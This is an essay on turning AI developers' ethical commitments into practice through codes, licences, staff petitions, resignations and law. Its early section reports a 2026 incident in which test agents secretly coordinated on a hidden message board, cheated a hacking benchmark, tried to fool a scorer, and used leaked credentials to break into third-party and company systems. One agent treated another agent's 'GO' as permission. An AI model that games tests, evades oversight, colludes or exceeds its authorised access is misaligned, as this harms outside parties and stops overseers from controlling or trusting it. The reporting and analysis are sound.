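# How AI developers' moral commitments become practice: professional culture, company rules, agreements between labs, and law

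## From a developer's conviction to a company's conduct

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, names the four biggest and their leaders: Anthropic, under Dario Amodei; OpenAI, under Sam Altman; SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, under Elon Musk; and Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs. Meta competes with them. These companies' models began as chatbots and now also work as agents, programs that operate a computer and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

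Many people who build AI systems think that some ways of building them are wrong. Here, a moral commitment means a developer's view, held privately or declared in public, that the company must or must not build AI in a certain way, regardless of profit. The public versions are often broad. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI makes a more definite promise to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *An Alien Mind* that no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards)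 or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Staff have made similar statements. In July 2026, employees of rival labs jointly signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

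*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, already cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### What made the matter urgent in 2026

AI has begun to do much of the work of building AI. If AI systems came to design and train their own successors, progress would speed itself up, which is called recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. By OpenAI's measure, agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. People at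 both companies still choose the research directions. But if progress has sped up as much as Amodei thinks it has since the summer, a three-month safety review now has to cover a larger jump in ability than it used to.

The best outside account of the Hugging Face incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work on OpenAI's premises for six days.

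In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

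That search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they were looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less for the answer keys that early press reports said they were stealing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent also took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and that agents then spent 13 to 19 July breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its servers.

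METR found that many of the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope but joined in because it would help the group's cheating research. One wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A few agents declined to take part.

The central facts in this account seem credible, because they are unflattering to OpenAI and OpenAI's own report agrees with them. METR took no payment, and it agreed the seven questions in scope with OpenAI. Six of them closely match questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. But OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and METR used about $400,000 of free credits on OpenAI's models to do the analysis. METR also says that some of its judgement calls in drafting were affected by its wish not to scare companies away from future investigations.

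The damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could be able to take over the entire internet. This is a forecast by the head of a competitor, but he adds that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

### Where a belief can stop

A sincere belief changes what a company builds only if several things happen. The person who holds it has to reach someone with the power to decide, who then has to turn it into a rule definite enough to apply even when doing so is inconvenient. Someone has to check whether the company follows the rule, and breaking it has to have consequences. The check counts as verification if someone other than the company does it, and the consequences, legal or otherwise, are called enforcement.

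In the Hugging Face case the trouble began at the first step, because the people who had seen the warning signs were not the people deciding whether to carry on. It seems unlikely that anyone involved was indifferent to safety. As early as late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 5 July, after this activity had crashed Artifactory, OpenAI opened a security incident. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but the tests resumed, and agents had rebuilt it by 8 July.

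OpenAI's checks also failed. It had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

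Two months later, worries among staff did affect a company's decision. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that October over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen at a lab whose leaders badly wanted to release a model.

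### One promise, five questions

This promise will be a recurring example: "We will not make this model more capable until we can show that it stays within its authorised task." The events of 2026 suggest at least four ways a company could follow this seemingly clear wording without serving its purpose.

A promise about "this model" may mostly shift effort to the next one. In August, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2%. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed.

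"More capable" refers to training, but many safety decisions are about release. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from customers did not require OpenAI to stop improving it. A rule about release alone would also have failed to cover the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

"Can show" is probably the hardest part. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release in September, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor and was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. This improvement falls well short of a demonstration. The news outlet Transformer pointed out that Astra is remarkably good at noticing when it is being evaluated, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Pachocki says that OpenAI is gradually becoming less able to rely on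 reading its models' reasoning.

A lab making the promise would also have to specify who can authorise a task. During the attack, one agent hesitated, noting that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its assignment. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then treated this as permission.

Even a well-drafted promise leaves the matter of what stands behind it. Five questions apply to any route by which a moral commitment might come to govern a lab, from a professional oath to a statute:

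1. Who decides whether the model has met the condition?
2. Who checks, and what access do they have?
3. What happens if the company breaks the promise?
4. Does the promise bind the company's rivals?
5. How much delay does it cause?

Today the answer to the first of these questions is often the company itself. It sets out its rules in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them in a model. In July several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote. So even a fairly definite rule can depend on the company that made it to declare that it applies.

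Amodei proposes that labs be checked by embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, watch how it trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). METR's six days at OpenAI were a small version of the idea, with the limits already described. Embedded evaluators provide verification, but their findings lead to enforcement only if somebody with power over the company acts on them.

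OpenAI later said that after the July attack it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held one large training run for longer, until 28 August. It is hard to say how far these pauses set back the next model, because researchers quickly found other uses for the idle computing power.

### Why a lab hesitates to go first

Suppose two labs both believe they are moving too fast, and both would prefer that both slow down. If only one slows down, it loses customers, investors and perhaps its best researchers, and the other sets the pace anyway. Each lab can work this out on its own, so both keep going, and the outcome is one neither wanted. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains by not holding back. Game theorists call the two-player case a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI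 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI labs and notes that the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone.

In a race to the bottom, labs cut safety work because their rivals might do the same. Anthropic has long hoped for a race to the top, in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. Both can happen at once, because a safety practice that attracts customers may spread while one that only takes time does not.

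Whether a lab acts on its convictions can depend heavily on what it knows about its rivals. When staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter about limits on military AI, they accused the government of playing the companies against each other by making each fear that its rival would yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An agreement to slow down is harder to arrange than a shared limit on customers, because a lab can train a model in secret. Anthropic remarks that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it argues that a pause by one lab would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company is in front.

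That is a conditional promise. A unilateral commitment, such as Anthropic's acceptance of embedded evaluators, is one that a company makes and keeps whether or not its rivals do the same. Both kinds are voluntary as long as no law requires the company to keep them. The same is true of promises that several companies make together. In September 2026, for example, the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace, and six companies signed a White House accord that the US president called "morally binding". Joint promises face a particular obstacle in antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States), which forbids competitors to agree to restrain competition. An agreement to build more slowly could look like such a restraint. Amodei thinks that some useful forms of coordination will therefore need government support, while Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust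 exemption before it acts on safety.

Some critics think the labs overstate how much competition constrains them. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reports. Otherwise, Sacks said, their appeals would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He has a point, since the belief that no company can stop unless everyone stops is convenient for the labs, and ABC News observes that the leading ones could in theory slow down at any time. OpenAI's two-week pause and its shelved model show that a single company can hold back despite competition. But holding back still puts a company at a disadvantage, and a two-week pause is a poor guide to how large that disadvantage would be after a year.

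## Professional codes, oaths and training

A lab that slows down alone can fall behind rivals whose staff are willing to carry on. A profession could in principle change this, because its rules bind its members wherever they work. If every engineer able to train a frontier model could lose the right to work for ignoring a known danger, a lab would gain little by looking for less scrupulous engineers. Doctors work under roughly this arrangement, and various people have proposed it for AI.

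### How a profession makes its rules bind

In medicine and the licensed branches of engineering, practitioners must train, pass an examination and obtain a licence before they practise. A disciplinary body hears complaints against them and can take the licence away. They also owe a duty to patients or the public that can override an employer's orders. In medicine this is a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first.

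That duty would be much less effective without the licence. A surgeon who thinks an operation is unsafe can tell the hospital that going ahead might end her career, and the hospital knows any other surgeon it calls will have the same worry. An AI engineer who objects to a training run can't make this argument, because AI engineers have no licence to lose and a colleague can take over the work the same afternoon.

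Several countries do not legally recognise software development as a regulated profession, and no general licensing standard exists, according to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This makes it hard to define who would be bound by ethical rules for AI developers.

### Why medicine's principles work

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) develops this worry most fully. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics. Mittelstadt did not find this convergence reassuring, because medicine's principles depend on institutions that AI development lacks.

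Part of the argument is that a doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, at least at some fundamental level, while an AI developer has no equivalent of a patient. The developer, the customer and the people the system affects may want quite different things, and the company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders.

Medicine also has a long record of rewriting its rules after failures. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi doctors' experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses in the United States. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers also overhauled its code of conduct in April, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE, 2026).

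This history has left detailed hospital policies and precedents, worked out by boards and ethics committees over decades, so doctors rarely have to reason from "do no harm" itself. An AI developer whose employer promises "fairness" has to decide what the word means, and two sincere developers may decide differently. If one of them gets it badly wrong, no professional body comparable to a medical board can impose a penalty.

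Hospitals need money too, and private companies develop many new treatments. But Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops these companies from putting profit ahead of patients' health, and that AI had no equivalent.

Mittelstadt doubted that AI developers shared aims, but more than 1,200 staff at rival labs have now signed a joint statement on pacing. Another worry was that developers might never learn what their decisions had caused, but OpenAI could read its agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. The lack of professional discipline and the lack of agreed practice still look like serious problems. A medical board can compare a doctor's conduct with an accepted standard of care, but a board of AI engineers would have no accepted test of whether a lab had kept a promise not to make a model more capable until it could show that the model stays within its authorised task.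 The board could more easily judge narrower failures, such as leaving available monitors switched off during a dangerous test.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) takes the opposite view and recommends medicine as the template for a code for AI developers. It argues that AI's impact on society may equal or exceed medicine's and that medical codes protect their professionals best. Such protection could help a developer who wants to refuse an order. But it seems to come largely from the institutions Mittelstadt describes, so copying the text of a medical code would not reproduce it.

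### The ACM code and its penalties

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes the nearest thing computing has to a general professional code. ACM is one of the field's largest professional associations, with nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. It adopted the current version of the code in June 2018, the first update since 1992 (ACM, 2018).

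The code puts the public good first, and parts of it are relevant to frontier labs. Members must report any signs that a system poses a risk of harm. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", although the code also warns that careless reporting can do harm. Members should keep information confidential unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. The code calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.

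Under these rules, an ACM member who saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in May 2026 would have had a duty to report it. The rule on unpredictable systems would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests, because it concerns deployment.

Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in 2022, anyone could file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days. The chair of its ethics committee could dismiss the complaint, or open an inquiry and recommend a penalty. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. A member who disputed the penalty could have a hearing before ACM's Council, where any finding needed the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. ACM now also has an appeals committee.

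In one use of these powers, the ACM Council voted unanimously in June 2021 to expel a professor of computer engineering who had corrupted peer review for at least three conferences. Among other things, he had passed reviewers' names and scores to his student and had the student draft favourable comments for reviewers to post. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* reports that he may not publish in ACM's conferences or journals until 2036.

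That is a severe punishment for an academic computer scientist, but it would hardly affect an engineer at a frontier lab who never publishes, and nobody needs to belong to ACM to train a model. ACM could also decline a complaint if another organisation had a greater interest in the matter or a government was investigating it, which would probably be true of any serious accident at a lab. Expulsions have been rare. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, as saying of discipline under the previous code that "it didn't happen a lot".

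### Does reading a code change what developers do?

A code with weak penalties might still work by changing how people think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read short descriptions of 11 dilemmas and, for each, either chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven of the dilemmas came from questions developers had posted online,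 about matters such as collecting users' data and reporting problems. The other four came from an earlier study of business students. One of these resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. The results did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

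This is decent evidence that showing developers a code once does not have a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. By a rough calculation, an experiment with groups of about 50 professionals would reliably detect only a shift of more than 25 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants also didn't risk a job, a bonus or a licence by answering either way.

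Research in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect, including the study of business students that they adapted. According to Cosmos' *AI ethics good in the machine*, Mittelstadt points to research in which codes changed behaviour only when organisations made them part of their culture, a condition that a questionnaire cannot reproduce.

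None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. Memorable disasters may teach more than principles do, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to know the story, and people who follow engineering scandals may already be more careful. ACM publishes case studies alongside its code, so courses could test the idea properly.

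Later research offers more evidence on working conditions than on the effects of codes or training. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. It found that awareness of ethical problems had grown and that the work had become more professional and routine, but that staff often still lacked training and support from their employers. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so the review is weak evidence about whether training improves decisions.

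In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied one team more closely. Jarvers was the governance officer at an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles, and ran a workshop there on 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. The developers favoured requirements that served users or their own work, and regarded those concerned with verification as box-ticking. The study covers a single small company, and an insider ran it. Still, the result is a little worrying for AI safety, where developers would have to value checks that bring them no immediate benefit.

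### Oaths and licences

In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025), a surgeon, proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind offered the wording as a starting point for people who know the field better. One line reads, "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed."

An engineer who took that literally and shared Pachocki's doubts about alignment and monitoring might have to leave a frontier lab. A colleague who swore the same oath but expected the controls to be ready in time could stay, and each would judge for themselves whether they had kept it.

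Some oaths are already in use. Khoury College, the computing school at Northeastern University, introduces all its students to one when they enrol, builds it into their courses and has graduates read it aloud. The *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, from a group at Oxford called OCTAI, is a public draft, published before there was any way to take the oath formally. The group began as Christian academics responding to interest from engineers. According to OCTAI's *Methodology*, they spent a year in discussion with scientists, philosophers and others, and then consulted people in industry.

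In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes a much stronger measure, requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would undergo standard training, demonstrate their competence and follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, and those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood. Sharma's leading example is the rush of AI tools for COVID-19 diagnosis and prognosis. One review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, often because of elementary errors, which would count as malpractice in a licensed profession.

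The legal scholar Bryan Choi is sceptical of holding AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and its members do not agree on standards. Sharma answers that this is why the field should professionalise, since a profession can force its members to work out standards. She seems right about the COVID tools, because statisticians already knew how to test a diagnostic model. Choi's objection is stronger for frontier models, where specialists do not know how to establish that a capable agent will stay within its authorised task. A licensing board could enforce good record-keeping and prompt reporting there, but it would struggle to judge which models are safe to build.

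A licence would improve on an oath by binding engineers at every lab in the country that issued it, though it would not reach labs abroad. It would also have to account for AI, which now writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic. Perhaps the law could require a licensed person to approve each large training run and answer for the decision. Professions can also use their rules to keep out competitors, as Sharma acknowledges. That danger led the US Supreme Court to strike down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding.

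A witness mentioned Sharma's paper at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing (Fordham University, *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*). In September 2026 the deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, said the AI industry needed to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). The following month, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) reported a Fordham law professor's argument for a code that would help developers resist pressure for profit. So far these are only arguments for a profession, and they give no one the power to withdraw an engineer's right to work.

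### Norms without a licence

Scientists generally need no licence to do research, yet most would be ashamed to fabricate data. They learn what counts as good work from supervisors and reviewers, and their careers depend on colleagues' respect. AI researchers could acquire safety norms in the same way. If the best candidates refused to join labs that hid bad test results, that alone would put pressure on those labs. Such norms seem to me the most promising answer to Mittelstadt, because they need no new law and have already worked for some research practices.

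Publication rules provide the clearest example. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a programme that sets reporting standards and calls for code and data that others can check. Navaie (2026), who describes the programme in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a stricter code of eight principles for safety research. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, and keep a running list of what they do not know. They would also commission at least one independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim, such as a lab's claim that its model stays within its authorised task.

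Current practice appears to fall well short of this. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With ten papers and a single coder, the sample gives only a rough picture. Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Three of the four groups of papers averaged between 0.75 and 1 on independent verification, so the write-up overstates the problem when it describes these scores as near zero in every group. Structured accounting for uncertainty scored zero in all four.

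Navaie names no conference, funder or lab that has adopted the code. A trial adoption is the last step in a four-stage plan for testing it. Until the later stages are complete, Navaie regards the code as a proposal and "not a validated intervention". Navaie recognises that adoption is another collective action problem, since hostile replication takes time and money, and therefore proposes that conferences require these practices for acceptance, funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims, and regulators write similar requirements into existing rules.

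Conferences can enforce such a condition only on people who want to publish there. OpenAI's July hacking tests were internal, so no reviewer would have seen the plans before the agents started. Inside a lab, colleagues have to uphold the norm. They apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the researchers who raised concerns would have had no professional licence to protect them if OpenAI had released the model anyway.

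## Petitions, refusals, resignations and whistleblowing by staff

The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have influenced OpenAI even though they had no licence or oath to back their objection. Staff at a frontier lab have other leverage. Few people can train a frontier model, so a lab that loses some of them to a rival also loses time. Staff also see test results and internal messages that regulators and journalists don't, and a warning from someone who builds these systems is harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner.

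Pay often discourages staff from protesting or resigning. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of a proposed US law of that name, cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages, so an engineer who falls out with the company can lose much more than a salary. An engineer on a work visa may also lose the right to stay in the country.

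Contracts can also keep staff quiet. Non-disclosure agreements forbid them to reveal confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and said it would neither enforce the clauses nor take back vested equity. Publicity quickly led OpenAI to change its policy, but the change required little of the company and didn't slow its research.

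A threat to leave is also less effective when other people or AI can do the work, and Claude models already write most of the code that Anthropic merges. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, expects lab employees to lose leverage over time and urges them to organise now. The prediction seems right for most engineers, though the few people who still choose research directions may become harder to replace in the meantime.

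### Petitions

In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking their chief executive to cancel the company's contract for Project Maven and adopt a policy of never building technology for war. Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with machine learning under the contract. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

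This was a real but limited success. Google remained free to do other work for the military, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Staff had no means of enforcing the pledge. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

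During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders in a joint letter to hold to Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said the agreement kept both limits. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the letter affected the terms.

The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 addressed the US government instead of their employers. They asked it to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked only for the means to slow down, so people who doubted that a slowdown was yet wise could still sign.

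The copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of whom withheld their names. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324. A tally reproduced by thezvi divides the signatures by each company's LinkedIn headcount, giving 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The overall figure of 4% is close to the share of Google's staff who signed the Maven letter. The headcounts include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers could be considerably higher.

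Nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and Amodei signed it. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The companies' involvement makes the statement a poor example of staff pressure on management. One reader commented on thezvi's post that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, and doubted that this one would persuade a US government reluctant to hand decisions to international bodies. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters extremely useful, because politicians know they lack expertise and a credible public signal makes it politically easier for them to act.

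The second reader's view has some early support. A week after the letter was published, a Democratic congressman cited it in calling for mandatory rules on AI (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). But a congressman's endorsement still falls far short of the international tools that the signatories requested.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, called the statement progress but criticized its mild wording as "softpedaling". He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed as widely about its safety. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought that many signatories would not have signed a call to stop.

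### Refusing the work

According to Bloomberg, some Google engineers went further than signing letters in 2018 and refused to build an air gap, a security feature that isolates a customer's systems from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. The engineers, known inside the company as the "Group of Nine", delayed it, but Google now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud to governments.

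An air gap is fairly ordinary engineering, so Google could always find someone else to build it. Training runs may become just as easy to reassign. Suppose a lab has promised not to make a model more capable until it can show that the model stays within its authorised task. An engineer thinks the evidence is too weak and refuses to start the next run. Her manager can ask a colleague, or perhaps an AI agent, to start it instead, so her refusal stops the run only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills joins her. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave during the 2023 board crisis and succeeded, but they were demanding Altman's return as chief executive, not a safety measure.

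The law gives only limited protection to employees who refuse orders. California's general labour law protects those who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but an order to train a model faster is usually legal. The proposed federal Act does not explicitly protect refusal, and Gitau and colleagues recommend that Congress add protection for people who refuse orders they reasonably believe to be illegal.

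### Resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He had spent three years doing research at the two companies (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

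Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Giving up that equity made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned equity in OpenAI.

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's alignment work. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, with ideas ranging from a select committee on AI to a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. But Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four more days in session before the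 November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

The interest lasted at least a few weeks. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that Coxon was due to testify on 5 October before the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills.

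Four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, a sequence ABC News notes. His resignation was not the only cause, and it probably affected when they endorsed a slower pace more than whether they did. Berkowitz also points to the coming elections and the unpopularity of data centres. The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, and Amodei had already signed the staff statement in July.

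He also revealed less misconduct than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. His account is good evidence of what people inside the labs believe and fear, but it gave investigators no particular act to look into.

Before Coxon left, Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises" (NE Herald, *‘World in peril’*, 2026). The letter started a debate among AI researchers. Coxon's blunter warning reached Congress, perhaps because the summer's hacking incidents had made the danger easier to picture.

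Resignations can also make AI development less safe. The people most worried about a lab's conduct are often the ones most likely to object to its next release, and they can't do that internally after they leave. They may also start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. They presented their company as more responsible, and five years later the two companies are each other's chief rivals.

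### Disclosure and its legal protection

In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

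Two legal regimes now address part of this problem, and a third is before Congress:

- California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.
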